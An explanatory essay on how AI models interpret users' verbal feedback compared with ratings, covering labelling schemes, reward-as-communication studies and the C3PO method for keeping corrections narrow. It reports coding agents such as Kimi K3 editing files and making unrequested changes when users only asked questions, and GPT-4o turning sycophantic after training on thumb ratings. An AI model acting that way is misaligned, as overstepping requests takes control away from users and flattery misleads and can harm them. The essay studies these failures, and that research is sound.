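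Kimi K3 did so in 31 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. A session could contain several questions, so the rates per question would be lower. The simulated user asked questions by design, so the test doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

The result also depends on what counts as a change. A human reviewer checked ten cases and agreed with the judge on seven. In the other three, the agent had edited only comments or documents, which the reviewer didn't think mattered. Lim and Neo kept their stricter rule, under which any edit counts. They estimate that about 55% of the flagged cases would stand by the reviewer's standard. That would leave roughly 29 of the 52 flagged sessions, or about one in ten of all 300, though an estimate from ten cases could easily be well off.

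Questions that contain a criticism are harder cases. In one session, the user asked Kimi K3 why it had chosen to let a failure pass silently, and whether that wouldn't create a duplicate task. Kimi agreed on both points, edited three files and made another change nobody had requested. Lim and Neo count this as treating a diagnostic question as an instruction. Under the rule in *SWE-WhatIf*, however, the second question would probably count as a correction, because it points out a case the agent's work didn't cover. The user may well have wanted a fix, but he had also asked for a reason, and the reason might have changed which fix he wanted.

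The rule for "Too long", which weighs how bad each mistake would be, helps here too. If the agent only answers and the user did want the fix, he has to type "yes, please fix it". If the agent edits three files and he didn't want that, he has to read the changes and perhaps undo them. Suppose the unwanted edit is three times as bad as the missed one. Then the agent should edit only if it is more than 3/(3 + 1), or 75%, sure that he wants the change. It can easily be that sure after "Could you fix the duplicate task?", but often not after "why is this slow?"

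A plain assessment, such as "this function is getting long", can be misread in the same way as a question. Studies of ordinary use show that agents overstep. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for developers' objections in 20,574 sessions and found seven common kinds of failure, including misread intentions and actions that went too far. Overall failure rates fell over time. *Wink* (2026), a study of how coding agents can recover from misbehaviour, has a category for changes the user didn't request. Neither study separates agents that took a comment for an order from agents that understood a real order and then did too much. *SWE-chat* describes a different kind of mistake, in which one user asked for an update to a project's README file, its introductory document, and the agent started running installation commands instead. The user interrupted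 it and repeated the request word for word.

### Next steps taken as verdicts

The opposite error is to mistake a new request for criticism of the previous response. Suppose a user gets a friendly draft of an invitation and types, "Now make it formal." She may have disliked the draft, or she may have planned to send one version to friends and another to colleagues. If she wanted both versions, the draft was fine, and an assistant would be wrong to note "user dislikes a friendly tone."

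This error matters most when developers sort users' messages automatically to find feedback for training. A widely used scheme for this comes from Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*. After removing unsuitable conversations from a sample of 300, they found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of the 223 that remained and sorted them as follows:

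- Repeating or rephrasing the request (37 cases).
- Pointing out an error with a correction, as in "No, I wanted..." (18 cases).
- Pointing out an error without a correction, as in "That's incorrect" (13 cases).
- Asking for clarification, where the user wants something that the answer should have included (24 cases).
- Praise, as in "Thank you!" (9 cases).

The scheme treats everything except praise as negative. It also relies on explicit wording so that labellers don't have to make complicated judgements about what users meant. This makes labelling cheaper and more consistent, but sarcasm, venting and indirect requests need those judgements.

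The prompt for automatic labelling presents all five categories as ways users respond after the assistant has made an error, and it gives "Are you sure?" as an example of asking for clarification. The user with the Suez slide would therefore count as giving negative feedback on a correct answer. The prompt does allow the answer "no feedback", which is the right label when a user moves on to a next step, but the labelling model often flagged messages as feedback when the human annotator hadn't. One user asked a chatbot how it worked and then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" The model labelled this as a request for clarification, while the human annotator treated it as a new request.

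The table shows where the scheme would probably put some of the remarks discussed above, judging by its definitions.

| Remark | What the user is doing | Likely label |
|---|---|---|
| "Perfect, just what I needed, another essay." | Complaining sarcastically | Praise |
| "You always ruin this." | Venting about one error | Error without a correction |
| "Are you sure?" | Asking how confident the model is | Asking for clarification (negative) |
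| "This function is getting long." | Making an observation | Error without a correction, or no feedback |
| "Now make it formal." | Moving to the next step | No feedback, or error with a correction |

Human labellers also have trouble telling a request for the next step from criticism. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) applied the same categories to every user message after the first in 109 conversations. One user wrote, "Good answer could you please continue from 17 step." Liu and colleagues labelled the first half as praise and the second as negative feedback. The negative label would be fair if the answer had stopped short by mistake, but if it had simply reached step 17, the user was just asking for more.

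In conversations from WildChat, a collection of chats with GPT models, Liu and colleagues labelled 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth turn onwards as feedback. It seems more likely that long conversations consist largely of adjustments and continuations, which are hard to tell from complaints, than that these users were dissatisfied almost all the time. Liu and colleagues mention another scheme that has separate categories for next turns and follow-ups and counts neither as feedback.

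New requirements can also look like corrections. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. Their scheme counts this as pointing out an error with a correction, although the recipe was a good answer to the original request. They call such feedback subjective and filter it out because it shouldn't shape answers for everyone. *SWE-WhatIf* would not count it as pushback, since its rules exclude information that the agent could not have had. Training on the first scheme's labels without the filter would teach the model that its recipe was bad.

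*From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), a study of students' chats with ChatGPT, similarly separates messages that repair a misunderstanding, which often begin "no i meant", from requests to expand or simplify an answer, such as "write that in simpler words". "Now make it formal" is closer to the second group. But a student who asks for simpler words may have found the first answer too hard, so these categories don't always show whether that answer was good.

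### Recognizing an act and responding to it

Current models may understand nearly all of these remarks and would say so if asked. Much of the evidence supports this. o3 scored 93% on stories that gave it all the information it needed, with instructions to look for the speaker's meaning. The models in the irony study correctly identified what speakers believed 97% of the time. GPT-5.6 Terra left the files alone in 94 of 100 sessions, though nobody asked it whether the user's messages were questions.

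Models also use feedback well once someone has identified it for them. In their 2026 experiments, Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash to improve answers from real conversations. When it saw the user's feedback, it fixed the problem the user had raised in 89% of cases, compared with 70% when it didn't. A human reviewer agreed only weakly with the automatic scoring of these cases, so the exact figures are uncertain. Before the experiment, another model had picked out the feedback, and Gemini 3 Flash had removed remarks that applied only to one user. Most of the confusions described above arise during that kind of sorting.

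Guo and colleagues conclude that models pick up clues about a speaker without fully using them when they judge whether a remark is ironic. In one version of the opera story, the singer praises the performance to a strict director because she doesn't want to take the blame, so her remark is a lie rather than irony. The models' ratings of how much she wanted to be believed rose from 0.14 to 0.91, a bigger change than in people's ratings, but their irony ratings fell much less than people's did.

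Something similar happened in one of Kimi K3's coding sessions, when the user asked whether there was a better way to keep software builds separate. In its reasoning, Kimi identified the message as a question, then considered that it might be inviting a solution, and guessed that the user wanted an explanation and "possibly implementation". After reasoning at length about the design, it edited the file. It could have answered the question and offered to make the change, but nothing in the session required it to settle what the user wanted before acting.

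## Is verbal feedback misread more often than ratings?

No published study appears to have measured this directly. A fair test would have people leave both a remark and a rating on the same answers, ask them later what they had meant by each, and count how often a model misread each one. Existing studies test how well models read remarks or look at how people use ratings, with different tasks and definitions of error.

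The question also conflates three quantities: how much a model can learn about what to change from a correctly understood label, how often the model or the software that prepares its training data misreads the label, and how much harm each misreading does. Software almost never mistakes a thumbs-down for a thumbs-up, but a thumbs-down carries little information about what to change.

### How much one label tells a model

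Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) come closest to comparing a remark with a bare verdict on the same task. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 hard questions, mostly about code, mathematics and logic, and had Gemini 3 Flash insert four kinds of error, producing 2,000 faulty answers. In one example, the error removed the condition from a command for deleting inactive accounts, so the command would have deleted every account.

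Gemini 3 Flash also wrote three complaints for each error, in the style of a user typing quickly. One gave the fix ("You put < instead of >"), one only named the problem ("Check your if statement"), and one was a bare verdict such as "Wrong." Two models then revised the faulty answers, and the table shows how often they fixed the planted error.

| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model |
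|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Bare verdict | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Names the problem | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| Gives the fix | 95.6% | 80.8% |

(For Qwen3-8B, the paper's text gives 42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with the fix, so the gain is 32 or 35 percentage points depending on which figures are right. The two middle rows rest on 400 cases each.)

"Wrong." is typed text, but it conveys no more than a thumbs-down. It improved the smaller model's result by about 10 points, and the full correction improved it by about three times as much. Gemini gained less from any feedback because it found most of the errors by itself. The bare verdict seemed to hurt Gemini on answers that reversed cause and effect. It fixed 79.6% of these with the verdict and 84.8% without it. With about 100 such cases, the difference may be chance, but a model told only that something is wrong could easily change the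 wrong thing.

All of these complaints were correct and concerned a known error, so the experiment measures information and not misreading.

Paid labellers take about three times as long to write feedback as to vote for one of two answers, according to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of training from human feedback. Ordinary users, however, write remarks anyway and rarely press the rating buttons. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found that developers using a coding assistant called Cider Chat rated about 200 responses, or 0.6% of turns, in about 2% of conversations. About 67% of conversations had at least one later message that a program could check for the user's sentiment. That figure is an upper limit on the share of conversations in which those messages express sentiment, since many of them may express none.

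Models can also learn from the text of critiques without converting it to a score. Luo and colleagues trained a model to produce answers that fit a given critique, then asked it for answers that would earn a positive critique. In their pilot experiments, this matched or beat two strong score-based methods.

### How often models misread remarks

The most detailed evidence comes from the 109 conversations that Liu and colleagues labelled. Two of the researchers labelled about half of these independently so that they could check how far they agreed. They report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

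κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of messages on which the two people agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 85% of messages and chance would produce 50%, kappa is 0.35/0.50, or 0.70. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Agreement between the two labellers, measured by kappa, was 0.70 when they only had to separate feedback from everything else, 0.74 with three labels (praise, complaint or neither) and 0.60 with six (the scheme's five categories and "no feedback"). These figures are respectable, but the labellers still disagreed fairly often about what users were doing, even though they had co-written the study and read the same guidelines.

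GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, did much worse. Its labels matched the human ones 41.6% of the time with two labels, 55.4% with three and 49.0% with six. Accuracy with two labels should be at least as high as with three, because merging "praise" and "complaint" into "feedback" can't turn a right answer into a wrong one. Liu and colleagues must have counted the two tests differently, so it is safest to conclude only that the model was right about half the time.

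With three labels, people agreed with GPT-4o-mini on only 30% of the messages it labelled as complaints and 26% of those it labelled as praise. A developer who trained a model on these labels would punish or reward many answers for no reason. Accuracy also depended on the prompt: with six labels, the same model was 22.3% accurate when given the prompt from the earlier study that introduced the scheme, less than half its accuracy with the new prompt.

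*WildFeedback* (2024) reports better results for GPT-4, a larger model. GPT-4's kappa with human annotators was 0.69 for detecting satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction, similar to how well people agreed with each other. The model used a list of signs of satisfaction and dissatisfaction derived from conversations already labeled thumbs up or thumbs down, so its reading of the text depended on scalar labels.

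The two studies also differ greatly on how common feedback is. *WildFeedback* found signs of it in 12.8% of the multi-turn conversations in WildChat, while Liu and colleagues labelled 165 of 206 messages from the same collection as feedback. One study would count many messages as missed complaints that the other would treat as ordinary conversation. Until researchers agree on what counts as feedback, a single rate of misreading for remarks won't mean much.

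Newer models probably sort remarks better, since they handle stories about sarcasm well, but nobody seems to have repeated the test on these conversations with a 2026 model.

### Corrections that hold for one person

A model can recognize a complaint correctly and still misjudge which users it applies to. Before testing real feedback, Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash whether each complaint should affect the answer for every future user with the same question. It answered yes for 47.9% of the complaints, which is the source of the estimate that about half of corrections hold for everyone.

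A human reviewer checked 165 of these verdicts and agreed with 86.1%, disagreed with 7.3%, and didn't know enough about the subject to judge the rest. The estimate is therefore probably close for this sample of English complaints, which another model had picked out. It covers only other users who ask the same question, so it doesn't show whether a correction applies to different questions. For example, "too long" might be a fair complaint for everyone who asks when the Suez Canal opened but not for anyone who asks why it was built.

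If a developer trained a shared model on all these complaints, roughly half would be overgeneralized even if the software had interpreted every one correctly. Ratings have the same problem, and it is harder to fix. A filter can exclude "it should be vegan" as one user's own requirement, but if she had only pressed thumbs-down on the recipe, the filter would have had no information about why she disliked it.

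### When a remark and a rating disagree

Some studies have collected text and a rating from the same person, which is nearly the comparison we want. *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026) used surveys in which sports fans scored their day at an event and described it in their own words. A language model predicted each score from the description alone. Its prediction matched the fan's score exactly in just over a third of cases and came within one point in two thirds.

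Most of this seemingly high error rate may have nothing to do with misreading. A fan might write only about the queue for drinks but give a high score because she loved the match. The description and the score reflect somewhat different things, so neither can serve as the correct reading of the other. A follow-up, *The signal is the ceiling* (2026), found that a better prompt raised the share of predictions within one point only from 67% to 69%. The kind of text made more than ten times as much difference as the prompt or the choice among capable models.

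Ratings of language models show a similar gap. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), an automated interviewer asked people about a model they had just used, and another program scored the sentiment of their replies. The same people also rated the model themselves. Their ratings correlated only weakly with the sentiment scores and were more lenient. A developer who looked only at the ratings would have thought users were happier than their words suggested, though the program may have scored those words too harshly.

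### What a rating leaves to guesswork

Ratings need interpretation too. If an annotator marks one answer as "slightly better" than another, training software has to turn that into a number. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) points out that "better", "same" and "worse" convert naturally to 1, 0.5 and 0, but it is less clear whether "slightly better" means 0.75. The paper proposes telling annotators that the label means 75% of people would prefer this answer. This gives the number a meaning, but annotators then have to guess how much other people disagree.

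The form of the question also changes the result. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) had some people score answers one at a time and others choose between two. For some pairs, the answer with the higher score lost the direct comparison. People who scored answers mostly explained what was good about each, while those who chose between them analysed the differences in more detail. The final label omits those reasons, and a choice between two answers also omits how large the difference was.

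Another problem is that people often use rewards to communicate, while many learning methods treat them as something to collect. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) studied this in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* by having people train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house and keep out of the garden. After each step, the trainer gave feedback on a scale from an electric shock (−1) through scolding (−0.5) and praise (+0.5) to a biscuit (+1).

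A dog could learn from this feedback in two ways. A reward-maximizing dog looks for whatever behaviour brings the largest total, usually counting later rewards a little less. A dog that treats feedback as a message instead asks what the trainer is trying to teach. It gives each possible target behaviour π* the probability

P(π* | history) ∝ P(π*) · ∏ P(fᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ, π*),

where fᵢ is the feedback it got for taking action aᵢ in place sᵢ. This is close to the reasoning of the pragmatic listener in the RSA model, with biscuits in place of words.

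The two dogs can learn very different things from the same trainer. Suppose a dog walks three steps along the path, turns into the garden for two steps, and then steps back out to where it began. A trainer who judges each step separately will praise the three steps on the path and the step out of the garden, and scold the two steps in the garden. If praise counts as +0.5 and a scolding as −0.5, each loop adds up to 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = +1. The dog that takes feedback as a message learns the route to the house, but the reward-maximizing dog learns to walk in circles and never reaches the house.

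Ho and colleagues found that 36 of 39 people gave feedback containing at least one loop like this. Most of them also said that a dog would prefer two scoldings and four praises to nothing, so they had the information to see the problem. Limiting the scale's labels to physical rewards and punishments, or to praise and scolding, made no clear difference. The habit weakened but didn't disappear when people trained one dog over eight days. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman et al., 2015), an earlier account of the experiments, reports that 24 of 37 people still rewarded the full loop on the last day.

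Many trainers also praised the dog for being on the path even when it was walking away from the house. They seem to have meant "you're allowed there" rather than "that was the right step". The scope of their praise was ambiguous even though they used no words.

People also adjust their rewards to the learner's earlier behavior. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) first showed each trainer a dog behaving badly, passably or well. The dog then took the same passable route in every group, avoiding the garden but not going the shortest way. On a scale from −50 to 50, the median feedback on its first step was +24 from trainers whose dog had behaved badly, −23.5 from those whose dog had behaved passably and −18 from those whose dog had behaved well.

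The sign of the feedback therefore depended on what the trainer had come to expect. MacGlashan and colleagues model this with the advantage function,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q is the value of taking action a in situation s and V is the value of what the learner would normally do there. If a route is worth 5 and the dog's usual route is worth 2, the advantage is +3 and the trainer praises it. If the usual route is worth 8, the advantage is −3 and the trainer scolds the dog for the same walk.

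If users rate assistants this way, a thumbs-up means "better than I expected from you", and the same answer from a better model might earn a thumbs-down a year later. Software that pools both votes as judgments of the answer itself would misread at least one of them. These experiments involved simulated dogs and small groups of online workers, so we can't use them to estimate how often this happens with chatbots.

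### Does the content of complaints help in training?

If remarks carry more information than ratings, training on what the remarks say should produce better models than training on whether they were positive or negative. Liu and colleagues tested this on conversations from WildChat and from LMSYS, a collection of chats in which people mostly compare models.

They selected 20,000 conversations for each version of the experiment and had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests whose first answers had drawn complaints. They gave it only the original request in one version, and added the first answer and the complaint in the other. They then fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on the new answers.

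A control used only the feedback's polarity (positive or negative). It trained each model with KTO, a method that doesn't need preference pairs, to move towards answers that had drawn praise and away from those that had drawn complaints. The researchers tested every model on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 of the longer and harder requests in WildBench. Higher scores are better on both.

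| Conversations | Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| LMSYS | Polarity only | 6.09 | 3.88 | 21.3 | −18.8 |
| LMSYS | New answers, complaint hidden | 6.53 | 5.87 | 28.7 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS | New answers, complaint shown | 6.68 | 5.86 | 24.5 | 41.5 |
| WildChat | Polarity only | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
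| WildChat | New answers, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| WildChat | New answers, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint raised MT-Bench scores in three of four settings and lowered WildBench scores in all four. The largest drop, for Mistral on WildChat, was about 20 points.

Training on polarity alone gave lower scores than training on answers written with the complaint in seven of eight comparisons, and it left Vicuna worse on WildBench than before any training. But the polarity version learned from the old answers, while the other versions learned from new answers by a stronger model, so the new answers, rather than the verbal feedback, could account for most of the difference.

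Liu and colleagues offer two guesses about why complaints helped on one benchmark and hurt on the other. The first is that training on requests that went wrong may help with easier tasks but not with much harder ones. The second is that WildBench requests are clearer and more complete, and a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow a clear request less closely. If the second guess is right, the model overgeneralized, because it kept guessing even when the user had already written everything down.

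Praise was also unreliable in LMSYS, where the requests whose answers drew praise were of lower quality on average than random ones. Liu and colleagues read these requests and found that many were jailbreaks, attempts to get a model to do something it should refuse, and that users praised the model for complying. They don't give a count, and in WildChat the praised requests were of slightly higher quality than average. But even if a program identifies this praise perfectly, training on it can teach the model to comply with jailbreaks. A thumbs-up from the same user would be as harmful, and it would contain no text that could reveal the user's intent.

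### A dispute about the judges

Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that the feedback is useful but the tests fail to detect it. Part of the case against feedback came from Liu and colleagues' comparison on LMSYS, which used a reward model, a program that scores answers. It scored the answer written with the complaint above the one written without it in only 48% of pairs, even when the complaint was included in its input, and in 19% when the complaint was left out.

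The reply separates whether a revision fixed the problem from whether a judge preferred it. Feedback clearly helped the models fix problems. On real conversations, it raised the smaller model's fix rate from 26% to 53%, a bigger gain than Gemini 3 Flash's. But the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, preferred the revisions Gemini 3 Flash made without feedback in 55.4% of comparisons and those it made with feedback in 32.5%, with the rest tied.

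Some of those preferences could be fair, because both revisions might have fixed the problem. So Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept only the cases where the revision made with feedback had fixed it and the other hadn't. On real conversations, the judge preferred the revision with the fix 34% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3-8B. On the planted errors, it did so 54.6% and about 81% of the time, respectively.

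They suggest that a judge tends to miss errors it couldn't have fixed itself, and judges by style instead. To test this, they had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of Qwen3-8B's revisions in which only one had fixed the error. Gemini chose the correct revision in 87.7% of pairs when it had been able to fix the error without feedback, and in 72.2% when it had needed feedback.

The figures for real conversations are less reliable than they look, because another automatic check determined which revisions had fixed the problem. Its agreement with a human reviewer was high on planted errors (a kappa of 0.81) but low on real ones (0.24), so some of the judge's apparent mistakes may be the check's. The check also had the user's complaint, whereas the judge compared the two answers without it. The result on planted errors is more trustworthy, and it still shows the judge missing Gemini's only correct revision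 almost half the time.

I don't think this fully explains the training results. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested revisions and didn't train any models, though they expect the same bias to appear in training. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 score both benchmarks with the same instructions, and it gave the models trained on complaints higher scores on most of MT-Bench. A judge with a general bias against feedback should have given them lower scores there too. The bias could still be stronger on long, difficult requests, where errors are harder to spot.

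### How much harm one misreading does

When a model misreads a remark in a chat, the mistake usually affects one answer, and the user can object. A misread label in training data has a tiny effect by itself, but thousands of them can add up if the errors aren't random.

Suppose 101 people choose between two answers, and each independently has a 60% chance of choosing the better one. The majority will be right about 98% of the time, so frequent individual errors do little harm. But if each person instead has a 60% chance of choosing the more flattering answer, the majority will choose flattery about 98% of the time, and adding voters raises that percentage. Similarly, when one model labels all the verbal feedback, it may repeat the same mistake across the whole dataset, such as counting each "Are you sure?" as a complaint.

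OpenAI had trouble with ratings of this kind in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It didn't isolate the effect of the ratings, but it acknowledges that such feedback can favour agreeable answers.

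The software probably interpreted nearly every thumb rating correctly, in that people who pressed thumbs-up did like the answer. The mistake was to assume that an answer people liked was also good for them. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI also had verbal feedback before the launch, and gave it too little weight. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some testers were more worried about changes in tone and style. These remarks were vague, while the standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the update, began to withdraw it three days after completing the rollout, and later called the launch the wrong decision. It has since committed to blocking launches based on testers'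 judgments even when the numbers look good.

So the testers' remarks contained a warning that the ratings lacked, but it was too vague to act on easily. A specific remark, such as "it agrees with everything I say", would have been harder to overrule.

Scalar rewards can also have effects beyond their intended scope. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT users could select. In training, OpenAI had rewarded answers that suited this personality, but in 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned those creatures.

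The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared nearly 80 times as often per response there as elsewhere. During training, the habit grew by almost the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them. OpenAI thinks reusing the model's own answers as training examples helped spread it. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures even more than its predecessor did because its training had begun before anyone found the cause.

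The reward here came from an automatic score rather than from people's votes, and nobody had misread a user. OpenAI used the score only where it was meant to apply, but the model carried the habit into conversations where nobody had asked for a nerdy assistant.

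## Can a correction be trained into a model without spreading?

In 2024, well before OpenAI's trouble with goblins, Stephan and colleagues saw lessons spread in a similar way when they trained a language model on ordinary verbal feedback, a problem they called overgeneralization. Their method for preventing it, C3PO (Contextualized Critiques with Constrained Preference Optimization), worked fairly well on a small model that is now long out of date. Its main idea, which is less dated, is to keep a lesson narrow by training on similar prompts where the lesson doesn't apply.

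### The experiment

Stephan and colleagues wrote half of their 100 remarks themselves and had GPT-4 write the rest. Some were everyday requests ("Be more concise when emailing my boss Jared"). Others were deliberately odd, such as one asking for gibberish whenever dinosaurs came up. Each one states when it applies, as the emoji remark does.

In one example, the feedback is to answer specific Python coding questions with only code. "Write a basic Queue class in Python" is in scope, "What good C++ libraries are there for trees?" is near-scope, and "When did the Haitian revolution begin?" is out of scope.

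The model was Mistral-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights. For each prompt, the researchers compared the original model's answer with the answer the model gave after receiving the remark. For 14 of the remarks, a simple rule gave a score of 1 if only the new answer followed the remark, −1 if only the original did, and 0 if both or neither did. For the other remarks, GPT-4 compared the answers on a five-point scale, which the researchers converted to the same range of −1 to 1.

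The in-scope score, S_in, is the average of these comparisons over prompts where the remark applies. The out-of-scope score, S_out, is the average of their absolute values over near-scope and unrelated prompts combined, because any change there is unwanted. Suppose the model drops its explanations on one history question and adds an explanation to another that originally had none. These changes would cancel out in a signed average, but S_out counts both.

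The combined score weights the two equally:

S_overall = (S_in + 1 − S_out) / 2.

The natural baseline is an overall score of 0.5, which a model would get by ignoring every remark (S_in = 0 and S_out = 0).

The researchers tried six ways of giving the model a remark. Two put it in the prompt with an instruction to apply it only where relevant, and one of these also had the model first reason about whether it was relevant. Two used context distillation, which here meant training the model to reproduce answers it had revised to follow the remark. The second of these also trained on negative examples, which paired near-scope and unrelated prompts with the model's original answers. The fifth trained the model on preference pairs alone, and the sixth was C3PO.

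| Method | S_in (higher is better) | S_out (lower is better) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.677 | 0.503 | 0.59 |
| Prompting with reasoning | 0.402 | 0.246 | 0.58 |
| Context distillation | 0.470 | 0.269 | 0.60 |
| Context distillation with negative examples | 0.367 | 0.133 | 0.62 |
| Preference training alone | 0.326 | 0.517 | 0.40 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 | 0.71 |

Prompting produced the best adherence to the feedback, but it also changed other answers a great deal, even though the prompt instructed the model to be selective. Having the model reason first halved this spread but reduced adherence by about 40%. Preference training alone scored below 0.5, which is worse than the model would have scored by ignoring the feedback.

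The equal weights are a choice, but prompting would beat C3PO only if following the remark counted more than three times as much as leaving other answers alone. In ordinary use, leaving other answers alone probably matters more, because a user may send twenty other requests for every email to her boss.

In one example of the spread, the remark was to use a question-and-answer format in a health clinic's brochures, and the near-scope prompt was to discuss how to develop a chatbot that helps patients with health insurance. The original model gave a numbered list of steps. With the remark in its prompt, it wrote a fairly normal discussion but inserted a section about question-and-answer brochures. After context distillation, it wrote the whole discussion as questions and answers. The model trained on preference pairs alone did the same, with 23 questions, many of them variations on how the chatbot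 would "handle" something. The model trained with C3PO gave a numbered list much like the original model's.

### How C3PO makes its examples

C3PO starts from the remark alone and needs no human labels. It builds its training data in five steps:

1. GPT-4 lists categories of prompts that are slightly broader than the remark's topic. For the Python remark, one category was data structures in various languages.
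2. In each category, GPT-4 writes some prompts that are in scope and some that are near-scope.
3. A fixed set of unrelated prompts comes from the Open Instruction Generalist collection, an existing public dataset.
4. The model that is going to be trained answers all of these prompts without seeing the remark.
5. The same model then sees its in-scope answers again, together with the remark, and revises them.

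Each in-scope prompt has a preference pair that ranks the revised answer above the original. The other prompts have only the original answer, which serves as an example of behaviour to keep. Each remark has 960 near-scope prompts and 960 unrelated ones.

The near-scope prompts are useful because the categories are broad. The request for a Python queue and the question about C++ libraries both concern data structures, so topic alone doesn't distinguish them. The model has to learn that whether the remark applies depends on the programming language and on whether the user wants code.

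GPT-4 could write a near-scope prompt to which the feedback did apply, so its instructions required it to check and revise these prompts. In the instructions' worked example, the topic to avoid is the quality of Airbus planes, and the first draft mistakenly asks for a story about an Airbus crash caused by a quality problem. The revision changes the plane to a Boeing.

### The loss, term by term

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss. C3PO's loss has three terms:

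L = L_DPO(in-scope) + λ₁ · L_SFT(unrelated) + λ₂ · L_SFT(near-scope).

The first term teaches the remark, using the direct method from Rafailov and colleagues. Let π be the model in training and π₀ the original, and let y⁺ and y⁻ be the revised and original answers to prompt x. Then

L_DPO = −log σ(β · [log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x))]),

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, which Stephan and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how far the model may move from its starting point.

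For the queue request, y⁺ is the bare code and y⁻ is the code with an explanation. At the start, π and π₀ are the same, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Suppose training makes the bare code 20 times more likely than before and the explained version 20 times less likely. The bracket is now about 6, β times that is 0.6, and the loss only falls to 0.44. Training can therefore still lower the loss a good deal by pushing the probabilities of the two answers further apart.

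The other two terms hold the model in place. For a prompt where the remark doesn't apply, the loss is

L_SFT = −log π(y|x),

where y is the original model's answer. This adds up word by word. If the model in training still gives the next word of that answer a probability of 0.8, the word adds 0.22 to the loss. If the probability has dropped to 0.1, because the model now wants to start writing code, the word adds 2.30. The unrelated prompts protect the answer about the Haitian revolution, and the near-scope prompts protect the one about C++ libraries.

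In tests on ten of the remarks, both weights had to be above zero. The exact value of λ₁ made little difference, and the researchers chose 0.2. Raising λ₂, the near-scope weight, above 0.1 cut adherence sharply but reduced the spread only slightly, perhaps because near-scope prompts are so similar to in-scope ones that preserving the model's behavior on near-scope prompts also limits how much it changes on in-scope ones.

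### Why preference training alone spreads

Without the last two terms, the model trains only on prompts where the remark applies. None of these examples has an explanation as the preferred response, so "answer Python questions with only code" and "answer every question with only code" fit the data equally well, and the model could learn either rule.

Some evidence suggests that the broader rule has an advantage. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* studied models that misbehaved widely after training on a narrow set of harmful answers, and found that the general solution was more stable and more efficient than the narrow one. A reader commenting on an earlier write-up of that work suggested that this is because a model with a conditional rule incurs a heavy penalty whenever it misjudges the condition, a risk that an unconditional rule avoids.

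C3PO's pairs also push hard. In ordinary preference data, either of two similar answers might win. Here the winner always comes from the reviser, π⁺, and the loser always comes from the original model, π⁻. Stephan and colleagues worked out what a model would learn from such pairs if training ran to its ideal end:

π*(y|x) ∝ π⁻(y|x) · (π⁺(y|x) / π⁻(y|x))^(1/β).

With β = 1, the ideal model is the reviser. With β = 0.1, the ratio is raised to the tenth power. Suppose the original model gives bare code 20% of the time and the reviser does so 60% of the time. The ratio is then 3 for bare code and 0.5 for an explained answer. Raised to the tenth power, these become about 59,000 and 0.001, so the ideal model almost always gives bare code.

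This is useful when the reviser follows the remark only some of the time, but the same arithmetic applies to every other difference between the two sets of answers. The revision prompt asked for an "amazing high-quality response", so revised answers may also have been more polished or more emphatic. A habit that is only 1.2 times as common in the revisions is amplified by a factor of 1.2¹⁰, or about 6. Real training stops well short of this ideal, but it shifts the model in the same direction. When the researchers lowered β to 0.05, which would double the exponent, the model followed the correction less and the correction spread more.

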